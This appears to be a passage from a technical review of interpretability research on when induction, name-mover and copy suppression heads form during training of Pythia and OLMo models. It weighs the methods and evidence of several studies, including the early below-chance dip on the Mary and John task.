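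The two dates are far enough apart that the order is probably right, but the induction score measures attention, whereas the function-vector score measures a causal effect on the output. A function-vector head might have had its characteristic attention pattern well before step 16,000. Comparing copying heads dated by attention with suppression heads dated by replacement would raise the same problem, and the gap between those dates may be much smaller.

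Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider whether these heads continue to do induction alongside other work, so that their attention only becomes more spread out. Against this, they point out that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially damages the model's ability to learn from examples. Under either account, researchers who traced heads backward from Pythia's strongest induction heads at the end of training would leave out many heads that did induction at step 1,000.

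Their results also make it harder to date the behaviour that induction heads support. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Both abilities are called in-context learning, so researchers can date the behaviour only after specifying which ability they mean.

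### Predicting the onset from the training setup

Step 1,000 would be a poor reference date if it only reflected when Pythia's designers saved a checkpoint. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, offer an independent estimate of when induction heads form. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50M, 125M and 350M parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size (the number of sequences per update) and the context length (the number of tokens per sequence). They saved 30 checkpoints per model, closely spaced at the start of training.

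At each checkpoint, they recorded the highest induction attention score of any head. They fitted the curve with three straight segments, for the initial flat stretch, the steep rise and the plateau, and dated onset to the point where the first two met. This is a systematic way to date when a score leaves zero. Because they used the best head at each checkpoint, the method dates when induction appears in the model, whichever head is responsible.

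For a batch of B sequences of C tokens each, the number of updates U before onset was

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

With larger batches or longer contexts, onset therefore comes after fewer steps but more tokens. With a context length of 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 steps (46 million tokens) for a batch size of 16 and about 780 steps (410 million tokens) for a batch size of 512. So a token count from one training setup, such as the 2.5 to 5 billion of Olsson and colleagues, isn't a good guide to onset in another.

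Model size made no significant difference once the formula included batch size and context length. The fit covered 35 models, including six Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy because both counts are a number of updates multiplied by the same batch size and context length, which produces some correlation on its own. In a stricter test, which fitted the formula on 28 models and predicted the other seven, it still explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation over five such splits. Onset also varied little between random seeds in the six setups that Aoyama and colleagues repeated.

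For Pythia's batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives an onset of about step 400, or 0.8 billion tokens. This isn't a fully independent prediction, since the fit included Pythia models. The Pythia models all share one batch size and context length, and the nearest released checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512, so their data can't locate the onset more precisely. The estimate still fits Yin and Steinhardt's date, since induction attention that starts to rise around step 400 could well be strong by step 1,000.

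Aoyama and colleagues repeated the fit with other measures. Their coefficients imply these onsets for Pythia:

| Measure | Onset |
|---|---|
| Attention to the token that followed last time | Step 410 |
| Direct contribution to that token's logit | Step 425 |
| Accuracy at predicting that token | Step 450 |

The differences are too small to trust individually, but they agree with the general finding that accuracy rises slightly later than the heads' scores. Part of the delay occurs because accuracy doesn't improve until the correct token ranks first, even if it has already climbed from last place in the vocabulary to second. In this case, at least, different measures give similar dates as long as the researcher uses the same rule to identify the onset.

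### The later dates for OLMo

Xu's dates are much later. Xu dated induction to the first checkpoint where at least three heads passed the screen, which was at about 6 billion tokens for Pythia 1B, 23 billion for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE. The checkpoints Xu used suggest that these dates are not the real onsets, so they are weak evidence that induction forms at very different times in similar-sized models.

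| Model | Earliest checkpoint used (tokens) | Last checkpoint before three heads passed | First checkpoint with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 1.1 billion | 6.3 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 10 billion | 23 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | None | 20 billion |

For OLMoE, this is just the date of the earliest released checkpoint. At least five heads already passed at that checkpoint, so induction could have formed at any time in the first 20 billion tokens.

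Checkpoint spacing also explains why the date for Pythia 1B is later than Yin and Steinhardt's. Xu's main analysis included no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000. In a separate check of the screen's noise level, Xu tested step 1,000 and found a head with a ratio of 125, above the threshold of 50. At least one strong induction head had therefore formed by 2.1 billion tokens, although the check doesn't show whether three had.

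OLMo 1B is harder to explain, because fewer than three heads passed at 10 billion tokens, when Pythia 1B would already have met the criterion. But OLMo 1B has only three induction heads by this screen at the end of training and never reaches five, so requiring three means waiting until it has as many as the finished model. Xu also reports that one of the three final heads passed at 2 billion tokens and a second by 10 billion, but elsewhere in the paper says induction first appears at about 10 billion. Those two statements can't both be right if the threshold is the same, so OLMo 1B's date could be anywhere from 2 to 23 billion tokens, depending on which figure one uses.

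OLMo may not have checkpoints early enough to show the onset. Aoyama and colleagues excluded the family for this reason, reporting that its first checkpoint was at 4 billion tokens. Xu reports 2 billion for the version used in the later study. Both checkpoints are at step 1,000, so the two versions probably had different batch sizes. Xu's version used about as many tokens per step as Pythia, and the formula would put its onset before step 500 for any context length from 1,024 to 4,096.

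The heads may still strengthen at different rates. Aoyama and colleagues found that when fewer training sequences contained repeated word pairs, the onset did not move significantly, but the score rose more slowly afterwards. A slower rise delays the point at which the score crosses any given threshold. They also found that such repetition is more reliable in the Pile, Pythia's training data, than in three other corpora. In 1,024-token stretches of the Pile, a little over half of reappearing tokens were followed by a token that had followed them before, compared with 14 to 30 percent in the other three. They did not test DCLM, which Xu gives as the training data for both OLMo models, so a slower rise in OLMo remains a guess.

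The missing checkpoints are therefore enough to explain OLMoE's date. For OLMo 1B, I think the three-head criterion accounts for most of the gap, and a slower rise may also contribute. Neither result is good evidence that induction begins later in OLMo than in Pythia.

### A reference date for Pythia

The best reference for Pythia is the rise in induction attention, which begins at around step 400 and is strong by step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. The 1B model fits this timing well. The head that ended training as its strongest induction head had a ratio of only 3.9 at step 512, and by step 1,000 the strongest head in the model had reached 125. No checkpoint was released between those two steps, so if a head crosses a threshold in that interval, the timing is known only to within about a billion tokens.

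It is less certain when induction heads first had a causal effect. Xu's removal experiment shows that they affected the 1B model's predictions by step 3,000, but Xu did not run it at earlier checkpoints. A suppression head that first has a reliable causal effect at step 2,000 would therefore come after induction attention, but not necessarily after induction heads began to affect predictions. If a suppression head already appears at step 1,000, the released checkpoints may not be enough to determine the order by any criterion.

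The reference date also applies only to induction heads, so any other copying heads that raise John's logit on the Mary and John task need separate dates.

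## Copy suppression heads across the Pythia checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues tracked induction heads, name movers and copy suppression heads through the same Pythia training runs. All three types appeared within roughly the first 3 percent of training. Their results are good evidence that copy suppression forms early in these models, but weaker evidence about whether it forms before or after copying.

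### Finding and scoring the heads

Tigges and colleagues tested models from 70M to 12B parameters on four tasks: the Mary and John task, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and choosing a plausible end year for a war (the Greater-Than task). They used only 70 Mary and John prompts, having found that larger sets did not give significantly better results. Seventy prompts are enough to detect large changes but not small ones, since an accuracy near 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points.

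For the models up to 2.8B, they also looked for a circuit at each of the 154 checkpoints. A circuit is a small set of connections between components that can do the task without the rest of the model. To test one, they ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from a prompt ending "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is John. If the model still gave Mary a higher probability than John, the circuit contained most of what the model used for the task.

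Testing every connection separately would have taken too long, so they estimated each one's importance from gradients, which measure how quickly the model's performance changes as an activation changes. They ranked the connections by this estimate and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance, considering at most 5 percent of the connections. Then they scored the attention heads in that circuit.

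| Head type | Score | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Average attention, in a repeated random sequence, to the token that followed last time | Attention only |
| Name mover | Share of samples in which the OV circuit, given full attention to a name, puts that name among the top five logits | OV circuit only |
| Copy suppression | CSPA score on ordinary web text | Attention and output together |

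These scores can change at different times even if the heads develop together. A head could have a perfect name-mover score without ever attending to a name on the Mary and John task. The CSPA score measures the share of a head's effect that copy suppression accounts for, but ignores the size of that effect. If removing one head changes the predictions by 0.10 and removing another changes them by 0.0001, both can score 80 percent. A rising CSPA score therefore shows that copy suppression accounts for a larger share of a head's effect, but that effect may still be very small.

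### The finished circuit in Pythia 160M

To find how the heads interact at the end of training, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on an altered prompt, held the other heads at their original values, and let the change reach only chosen later components. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on backward through the model. They found the following circuit in the 160M model.

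| Head type | Heads | Role on the Mary and John task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H6 | Records which token came just before |
| Induction | L4H6, L4H11, L5H0 | Help signal that John has appeared before |
| S-inhibition | L6H6, L7H2, L7H9 | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | L8H2, L8H10, L9H4, L10H7 | Copy Mary |
| Negative name mover | L9H1 | Works against Mary |
| Copy suppression (helpful) | L8H9 | Lowers John |
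| Copy suppression (harmful) | L9H5 | Works against the correct answer |

(The L10H7 in this table is a name mover and has nothing to do with GPT-2 Small's L10H7. The labels give only a head's position in its own model.)

At the second "John", an induction head attends to "went", the word after the first "John". It can do this only because John has already appeared, so its output also carries information about the repetition. The S-inhibition heads use that information to direct the name movers' attention. When the researchers removed the positional part of the S-inhibition signal, the name movers attended less to Mary and more to John, and the logit difference fell. The copy suppression heads don't use this signal, so L8H9 must find John another way.

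A head needed a CSPA score above 10 percent to count as a copy suppression head, far below the 76.9 percent that L10H7 scores in GPT-2 Small. The label is therefore weak evidence that L8H9 works the same way as L10H7. The evidence that L8H9 matters for this task is stronger, because Dahiya and Blondin independently selected it as the main suppressing head in the mature 160M model.

### Why suppression lowers a different name in Pythia

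GPT-2 Small's copy suppression heads lower the prediction for Mary, the correct name, whereas L8H9 lowers the prediction for John and so helps the model. Tigges and colleagues attribute this to L8H9 lowering whichever strongly predicted name appears more often. McDougall and colleagues had cautioned that they lacked a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in the larger models they examined, so such a difference was possible.

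Dahiya and Blondin found that L8H9 gives 93 percent of its attention to the second mention of John alone. If the head attended equally to every mention of a strongly predicted name, John's two mentions would together receive two thirds of the attention and Mary's single mention the rest. The number of mentions therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something must favour the second John over the first. It also can't explain why the two models differ, because both were given the same prompts.

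The order of the layers may explain the difference. All four of the circuit's name movers are in layer 8 or later. Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so L8H9 cannot respond to these heads' promotion of Mary. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, name movers promote Mary before L10H7 runs, and L10H7's attention to Mary depends partly on their output.

The two harmful heads in Pythia 160M, L9H1 and L9H5, fit this account. They are in layer 9, so they can read what the name movers L8H2 and L8H10 have written. They also do less harm when the name movers are disabled, as expected if they respond to the promotion of Mary. This is still an inference from the circuit's layout. A direct test would disable only the two name movers in layer 8 and check whether L9H5 then attends less to Mary.

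If the inference is right, the same mechanism could produce both signs. A suppression head would tend to lower John if it acts before the name movers and Mary if it acts after them, and one model could contain both kinds of head.

### Heads that change roles

The circuit above is from the last checkpoint, and some of its heads scored differently earlier in training. L4H6 began to score as a name mover around 4 billion tokens (about step 2,000), then abruptly stopped around 30 billion (about step 14,000). By the end of training it was one of the circuit's induction heads.

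L4H6 could have been an induction head throughout, with an OV circuit that for a while copied names strongly enough to put them among the top five logits. Induction heads and name movers both need an OV circuit that copies, and the name-mover score tests only that copying. Determining whether the head's role really changed would require its attention pattern on the Mary and John prompts at each checkpoint.

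A similar exchange occurs among successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The 160M model's main successor head, L5H9, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11H0 was showing more of it. Task performance stayed stable through such changes. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may contribute to this stability, but they do not establish the mechanism.

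They also tested whether the overall algorithm changed when individual heads did. For each of the circuit's three main steps, they calculated how much of the effect came from heads of the types they had identified:

share = (sum of absolute effects of the identified heads) / (sum of absolute effects of all heads).

In the final step, name movers and copy suppression heads produce most of the direct effect on the logit difference. In the step before it, S-inhibition heads affect the name movers, and in the earliest step, induction and duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads. The researchers calculated the share of each step's effect due to these heads. They did this at every checkpoint of the 160M model after all the head types had appeared, and at about a third of the checkpoints in larger models up to 2.8B. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for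 the final step, with no dramatic shifts.

This is good evidence that the same types of head continue to account for most of the direct effect. It is less informative about suppression, because the final step combines suppression with name moving. If the name movers' share of the direct effect rose from 50 to 70 percent while the copy suppression heads' share fell from 25 to 5 percent, the combined share would stay at 75 percent even though suppression had almost disappeared. Absolute values also omit the direction of an effect, so the share would rise if L9H5 became more harmful. The measurements begin only after every type of head has appeared, so they can't show which type came first.

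### When each type appears

Tigges and colleagues report these periods for the models that learn the tasks.

| Head type | Training tokens | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Soon after 2 billion in most models | From about 1,000 |
| Name mover | 2 to 8 billion | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Copy suppression | The same timescale, at varying speeds and strengths | 1,000 to 4,000 |

Performance on the Mary and John task begins to improve as the name movers appear or soon afterwards. The 70M model never learns the task. The models from 410M to 2.8B learn it fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models have learning curves more like the 160M model's. So beyond a certain size, larger models don't learn the task sooner. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the heads can develop only so fast, and that this limits how fast performance can improve.

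The claim of consistent timing holds up reasonably well relative to the whole of training, since a window of 6 billion tokens is only 2 percent of a 300-billion-token run. But the window ends at four times the token count where it starts, so one model could develop suppression heads after four times as much training as another. The model sizes also aren't independent tests, because all Pythia models train on the same data in the same order.

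The heads seem to form when the model's performance improves, but this match is less convincing because the method could produce some of it automatically. The researchers scored only heads in the circuit, which they chose for its contribution to performance. They acknowledge that circuits found when a model performs poorly are generally not meaningful. If a suppression head formed before the model could do the task, the search might leave it out. Its score would then enter the total only when performance improved, and the head would seem to have formed then. The path-patching results are better evidence that these heads support performance, although they come from after the circuit had formed.

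Circuit membership also keeps changing. Tigges and colleagues compared the circuit at each checkpoint with the final one by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. This similarity rose over training, but components still entered and left at every checkpoint. The total score of the heads in the circuit can therefore rise or fall even if no head's score has changed.

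The way the researchers combined the scores adds another difficulty. A workshop version of the paper plotted only the top-scoring head of each type in each model, which favours large models because they have more heads that might score highly. In the later version, presented at NeurIPS, Tigges and colleagues plotted the sum of the scores in each circuit, normalised across checkpoints. This reduces the dependence on one head but hides how strong the behaviour is. In the following made-up example, normalising means dividing each model's totals by the highest of them.

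| Training tokens | Model A: total (normalised) | Model B: total (normalised) | Model C: total (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 4 billion | 0.4 (0.50) | 0.04 (0.50) | 0.4 (0.13) |
| 8 billion | 0.8 (1.00) | 0.08 (1.00) | 0.8 (0.25) |
| 300 billion | 0.8 (1.00) | 0.08 (1.00) | 3.2 (1.00) |

Normalised curves can hide differences in strength and create apparent differences in speed. Models A and B have identical normalised curves, although A's total is ten times as high. Models A and C have the same totals up to 8 billion tokens, but C's normalised curve is lower over that period, only because its total continues to rise later. This makes C seem to develop suppression more slowly than A.

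In the figure showing unnormalised CSPA scores for individual heads in the 160M model, the axis reaches only about 0.006, compared with about 0.4 in the workshop version's comparison across models. If 0.006 is a proportion, the highest score is about 0.6 percent, far below the 10 percent that L8H9 needed to count as a copy suppression head. The appendix defines the score as the usual ratio and does not explain the smaller scale.

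The figure may show the difference between two divergences before the researchers divided it by the baseline. Values of a few thousandths would be unsurprising for that difference, but it would also depend on the size of the head's effect, so its curve could rise at a different time from the ratio's. Until someone recomputes the scores, the height of these curves is not good evidence of how strongly the 160M heads suppress copying.

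Even without these problems, "the same timescale" would not show whether induction or suppression comes first. The released checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens are at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. If induction first appeared at step 1,000, suppression could first appear at that step or at step 3,000 and still fit the description.

The order is clearer for L8H9 itself. Dahiya and Blondin found it nearly inert at step 2,000 and strongly engaged at step 3,000, whereas induction attention in Pythia is already strong by step 1,000. L8H9 also seems to form after at least one copying head, since L4H6 began to score as a name mover at about step 2,000. But that score measures only whether L4H6's OV circuit could copy names, not whether the head was already raising John's logit on the task.

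## The early preference for the repeated name

At step 2,000, when L8H9 is still nearly inert, Pythia 160M does worse than chance on the Mary and John task. Dahiya and Blondin tracked accuracy through early training in three Pythia models. In each model, accuracy starts near 50 percent, falls well below that, and later climbs to almost 100 percent. They call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor and the last checkpoint of the run the mature checkpoint.

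| Model | Floor | Accuracy at the floor | Logit difference at the floor | Logit difference at maturity | Median rank at the floor (John, Mary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | Step 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | +3.790 | 7, 13 |
| 410M | Step 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | +3.093 | 10, 24.5 |
| 1B | Step 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | +3.226 | 57, 98 |

(Rank 1 is the model's most likely next token.)

A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50 percent, so a score of 32 percent means that the model has learned something that favours John over Mary. Both names are still unlikely at the 160M floor, where John has an average probability of 2.4 percent and Mary 1.2 percent. Greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely token, produces neither name on 98.67 percent of the prompts.

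Meanwhile, the model's loss on ordinary text, measured on a fixed sample from the Pile, fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The two trends are compatible. Names often recur in ordinary writing, so a tendency to repeat them could well lower the average loss, even though it leads to wrong answers on the Mary and John prompts.

The dip doesn't depend on the original prompts. With new names and sentence templates, accuracy at the 160M floor was 34.2 percent. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, it was 2.9 percent at 160M and 14.7 percent at the other two sizes. Dahiya and Blondin also tried two-token names, scoring the probability of the whole name, and accuracy was 7.5 percent at step 2,000 and 93.3 percent at maturity. Because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, they chose the floor with one set of names and checked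 it with another, which gave the same checkpoint. The dip also recurs in nine other training runs at 160M.

The released checkpoints show only that the 160M minimum lies between steps 1,000 and 3,000. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a separately trained model with more closely spaced checkpoints, the minimum is at step 2,850. This falls within the same window, but the two runs may have reached their minima at different steps, since their losses on held-out text still differed by 0.287 at step 1,000.

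### Comparison with the smoother learning curves

Tigges and colleagues report that once a model begins to learn a task, its performance generally doesn't decrease, apart from minor fluctuations. This is consistent with the early fall in logit difference if learning begins when the logit difference starts to rise, because the fall comes before that. Still, their description leaves out a sizeable change. In the 160M model, the logit difference at its lowest point is about a fifth as large as in the mature model and has the opposite sign. Even their 70 prompts would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 32 percent from one of 50 percent.

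Their circuit analysis was poorly suited to explaining the dip. Its target of keeping 80 percent of the model's performance has no clear meaning when that performance is negative. Their evidence that the algorithm is stable also comes only from after the dip.

Results on other tasks vary. On the Greater-Than task, which both groups used, Dahiya and Blondin found that accuracy at step 1,000 was 32.0 percent for the 160M model and 26.7 percent for the 1B model, but 55.3 percent for the 410M model. On a task that asks for a country's capital after mentioning a competing country, accuracy fell from 56.7 percent at step 512 to 8.3 percent at step 3,000, then reached 91.7 percent by the end of training. They did not establish such a dip for subject-verb agreement. "Generally non-decreasing" is therefore a fair description of later training, but a poor one of the first few thousand steps on tasks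 where a wrong candidate competes with the right one.

### The reversal at the second mention

To find where in the prompt the wrong preference arises, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal state at one word at a time. At the second "John", they patched in the residual stream from the prompt that has "Alice" there instead, using layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model. In another version, they inserted random vectors with the same length as the originals.

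| Position and replacement | Change in logit difference at the floor | Change at maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Second John, state from the Alice prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second John, random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First John, random vector | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Mary, random vector | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Word after the first John, random vector | −0.815 | −4.450 |

At the floor, the Alice swap raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200, so the model slightly preferred Mary. At maturity, the same swap lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors had almost exactly the same effect, so the effect comes from removing the state at the second John and has little to do with Alice. At the other positions, only random vectors are informative, because the Alice prompt is identical to the original up to the second John and a swap at any earlier word would change nothing.

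The effect changes sign only at the second John. The early part of this result holds for most choices of layer. In the retrained model at step 2,000, the Alice swap raised the logit difference by 0.39 to 0.45 in each of the first three quarters of the network and by 0.13 in the last quarter. The reversal also appears on the hand-written sentences at all three sizes, where the swap changed the logit difference by +0.882 and then −2.150 at 160M, +0.344 and then −3.899 at 410M, and +0.403 and then −1.565 at 1B. Every interval excluded zero.

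The change of sign is easy to overinterpret, because any intervention that erased the model's preference would raise a negative logit difference and lower a positive one. At both checkpoints, the swap leaves the 160M model's logit difference fairly close to zero. The safest reading is that the early preference for John and the later preference for Mary both depend on the state at the second John. The experiment doesn't show whether that state changed during training or whether later components came to use it differently.

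The swap also can't show which information in the state causes the harm, because it removes everything at that position, including John's identity, the fact that he has appeared before, and whatever individual heads have written there. Editing the text has the same limitation. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second John with a third name in the prompt itself, accuracy at the 160M floor rose from 30.9 to 50.4 percent. The logit difference rose by 0.833 (95 percent interval 0.681 to 1.023), mostly because John's logit fell. Without the second John, the model had almost no preference, but the edit removed both the repetition and one mention of his name.

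### Selecting and replacing the heads

The evidence about particular heads is more specific. Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn on a set of selection prompts and kept the heads whose replacement improved two measures. One was the probability of the correct name. The other was the three-name margin,

margin = logit(IO) − max(logit(S), logit(ALT)),

where ALT is a name that does not appear in the prompt. The margin guards against a misleading kind of improvement. Suppose that a replacement lowers John's logit from 6 to 4 and raises Alice's from 4 to 5.5, while Mary's stays at 5. The ordinary logit difference rises from −1 to +1, but the margin rises only from −1 to −0.5, because Alice now beats Mary.

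This screen left 21 of 144 heads at 160M, 17 of 384 at 410M, 22 of 128 at 1B and 12 of 144 in the retrained 160M model. Dahiya and Blondin ranked these heads on a separate set of prompts and froze the chosen sets of heads before measuring the effects they report. With so many heads to choose from, some will look harmful by chance on any one set of prompts. Testing the frozen sets on new names and templates removes this selection bias.

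For the test, they applied mean replacement to the frozen heads at the final position of held-out Mary and John prompts. They computed the averages from prompts that had no repeated name and used many names in both orders, so the averages were unlikely to favour a particular name.

A further experiment tested whether the heads carry a name's identity or only respond to repetition. A head reads a value vector, the W_V x(j) in the formula for its output, from each position it attends to. Dahiya and Blondin took a prompt with John at both mentions and a second prompt with a different name, such as Alice, at the first mention and John at the second. In the first prompt, they replaced only the frozen heads' value vectors at the first mention with those from the second prompt. A head that responded only to repetition should not start promoting Alice.

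The table gives both sets of results at the floor, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Average output: logit difference | Average output: three-name margin | Value swap: three-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | +0.804 (0.529 to 1.132) | +0.501 (0.209 to 0.846) | +0.972 (0.806 to 1.137) |
| 410M | +0.285 (0.179 to 0.388) | +0.226 (0.103 to 0.345) | +0.596 (0.436 to 0.742) |
| 1B | +0.381 (0.165 to 0.640) | +0.139 (−0.064 to 0.404) | +0.212 (0.128 to 0.315) |
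| 160M, retrained | +0.180 (0.004 to 0.362) | +0.115 (−0.072 to 0.292) | +0.412 (0.313 to 0.518) |

Replacing the heads' outputs with averages raised the logit difference in all four models, but only barely in the retrained one. On the stricter margin, the result is clear only for the released 160M and 410M models. The intervals take into account that prompts with the same template tend to give similar results, but they are rough because there were only three templates to resample for the released models and four for the retrained one.

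The size of the effect also varies across the three models. Relative to the logit differences at the floor, the replacement would remove the whole preference for John at 160M, about 70 percent of it at 1B and about 40 percent at 410M. These shares are approximate because the prompts were different. At 410M, something other than the selected heads' prompt-specific output probably accounts for much of the preference.

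The value swap gave the more consistent result. At 160M, it lowered John's logit by 2.025 and raised the substituted name's by 2.257. The logits moved in the same directions in the other models, with changes ranging from −0.364 and +0.417 at 1B to −0.732 and +0.754 at 410M. The heads as a group therefore copy the name from the first mention. Not all 21 heads in the 160M set necessarily do so, since a few heads that copy strongly could produce the whole effect.

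A separate check supports the same conclusion. Dahiya and Blondin listed the five heads that contributed most directly to John's lead at each floor, then checked whether each head attended to John and had an OV circuit that copies his name. Four of the five met both criteria at 160M, and all five did at 410M and 1B. The five heads at 160M are L5H9, L10H7, L5H5, L4H6 and L9H7. The frozen set contains all five, although the screen did not use direct contributions.

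### Matched controls

Any group of heads that attend to names and write strongly at the final position might have the same effect. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin built 200 control sets for each of the released 160M model and the retrained one. Each control set had as many heads as the frozen set, taken from the same layers. The researchers matched the control heads to the frozen heads on attention to each of the three name mentions, the size of the output, its projection onto John's unembedding vector, and how strongly the value vector depended on which name came first.

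In the released model, the frozen set raised the logit difference by 1.092 on these prompts, while the control sets changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056. The result was much weaker in the retrained model, where the frozen set raised the logit difference by 0.319 and the best control set raised it by 0.316. On the three-name margin, the best control did slightly better than the frozen set, at 0.250 compared with 0.240.

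Even the clear result in the released model is less impressive than it looks. The frozen sets are as large as the groups that passed the screen, and the control sets exclude the frozen heads, so the controls seem to consist entirely of heads that failed the screen. Their small effect is therefore expected. Close matches may also be scarce. In layer 9, for example, four of the 12 heads are in the frozen set, which leaves only eight candidates to match them. The controls do show that attention and output strength alone don't make a head harmful, but they add little to the evidence that the frozen heads are copying.

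### Two explanations that failed

A model might detect that two names match and give the repeated one an extra boost. In that case, two mentions of John would raise his logit by more than the sum of what each mention does alone. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by varying whether John appeared at the first and second subject positions. Writing z₁₁ for his logit when he appears at both, z₁₀ and z₀₁ when he appears at only one, and z₀₀ when he appears at neither, the extra boost is

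I = z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁ + z₀₀.

In a made-up example, John's logit is 4 without either mention, 6 with only the first and 5.5 with only the second. Adding the separate gains of 2 and 1.5 would give 7.5 with both mentions. If the logit is actually 6.45, the extra boost is −1.05. The measured value at 160M was similar, at −1.052 (−1.122 to −0.986). The other values were −0.803 at 410M, −0.335 at 1B and −1.250 in the retrained model, all with intervals below zero. A second mention can still help John, as in the example, but it adds less than it would alone. Ordinary copying is enough to produce a preference for John, because his name fills two of the three places from which a head can copy a name.

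Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the harm comes instead from a single direction in the residual stream that marks the second John as a repeat. At the 160M floor, they found a direction that separates repeated from non-repeated names and subtracted it from the residual stream at the second John. Accuracy fell from 31.7 to 29.0 percent, and to 23.0 percent when they subtracted four times as much. Subtracting random directions had almost no effect. The information that John has appeared before may therefore already help the model slightly at the floor, even while copying hurts it.

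This also illustrates why being able to read information from a model is little evidence of how the model uses it. *Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop paper on the same dip, reports that a linear classifier could detect the repetition with 99 percent accuracy during the dip. But a classifier trained on the randomly initialised model already reached about 89 percent. The subtraction experiment is more informative, but it rules out only one linear direction, so a signal spread over several directions could still contribute to the harm.

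Dahiya and Blondin also checked whether these heads limit the damage early in training through how they divide their attention between the two Johns. They compared each head's normal attention with an equal split between the mentions, and the three-name margin differed by less than 0.02 in all seven cases they tested. Some intervals extend beyond that, so they can't exclude a small effect, but nothing suggests that the heads had learned to do this.

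### Whether the copying heads are induction heads

An induction head has to both match an earlier token and copy, and Singh and colleagues treat these as separate steps. Dahiya and Blondin's experiments test only the copying, so they don't show how the heads find John.

The new sentence templates give some evidence that induction is unnecessary here. In the store example, the final "to" has appeared earlier, so an induction head can match it. Templates such as "After the meeting, John and Mary grabbed coffee, and John handed the cup to" contain no earlier "to", so the strict induction rule can't make either name more likely at the final position. Accuracy on the four new templates still fell to about a third.

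Another way to approach the question is to compare against the labels from Tigges and colleagues, which neither paper does. The comparison is valid only if both groups studied the same training run, because head numbers have no fixed meaning across runs. For example, the frozen sets for the released and retrained 160M models share only L8H2 and L11H11, about as many heads as chance would give.

Both papers call their model Pythia 160M, but neither specifies whether it was trained on the full Pile or the version without near-duplicates. Dahiya and Blondin compare their retrained model with the one trained without near-duplicates, but this doesn't establish which one they used for the main experiments. Both groups independently identified L8H9 as a head that lowers John's logit. This is the best evidence that they used the same training run, since two unrelated runs would be unlikely to match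 on one head out of 144. The comparison below is therefore reasonable, but the shared run is unconfirmed.

| Label in the finished circuit | In the frozen copying set | Not in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | L4H6, L4H11 | L5H0 |
| Name mover | L8H2, L10H7 | L8H10, L9H4 |
| S-inhibition | L6H6 | L7H2, L7H9 |
| Previous-token, negative name mover or copy suppression | None | L2H6, L9H1, L8H9, L9H5 |

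The set contains four of the seven induction heads and name movers, compared with about one expected by chance. This overlap makes sense because the OV circuits of these head types should copy. But 16 of the set's 21 heads are not in the finished circuit, including the successor head L5H9, one of the five strongest contributors to John's lead at the floor.

The two heads labelled as induction heads probably contribute to the dip through something other than induction. On this task, induction heads are known to act at the second John, as Wang and colleagues also found in GPT-2 Small. But Dahiya and Blondin replaced outputs at the final position and swapped value vectors at the first John, so neither intervention directly targets what induction heads do at the second. L4H6 had also begun to score as a name mover by about the 160M floor, so it may simply have copied John whenever it attended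 to that name.

The name movers L8H2 and L10H7 are easier to explain. A head that copies whichever name it attends to would promote John early in training, then Mary once the S-inhibition heads shift its attention to Mary. This fits the frozen 160M set, which later stops being harmful and eventually helps the model.

L6H6 is more puzzling, because in the finished model it steers other heads away from John. *Talking Heads* (2024) supports this role with separate experiments on Pythia 160M, which also indicate that L6H6 receives information from the induction head L4H11. At the floor, L6H6 might have steered later heads towards John instead, or copied his name directly. The screen would have selected it in either case. The same paper identifies L9H5 as a mover head, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that it suppresses copying, so even the labels for the finished model are not entirely settled.

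This evidence suggests that the early preference for John comes largely from heads whose OV circuits copy names, a few of which also do induction elsewhere. Scoring all 21 heads on repeated random sequences at step 2,000 would show how many were already induction heads. Recording where each head attends from the final position would show whether they attend to John by matching an earlier pattern or attend to names in general.

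## How the suppressing head develops

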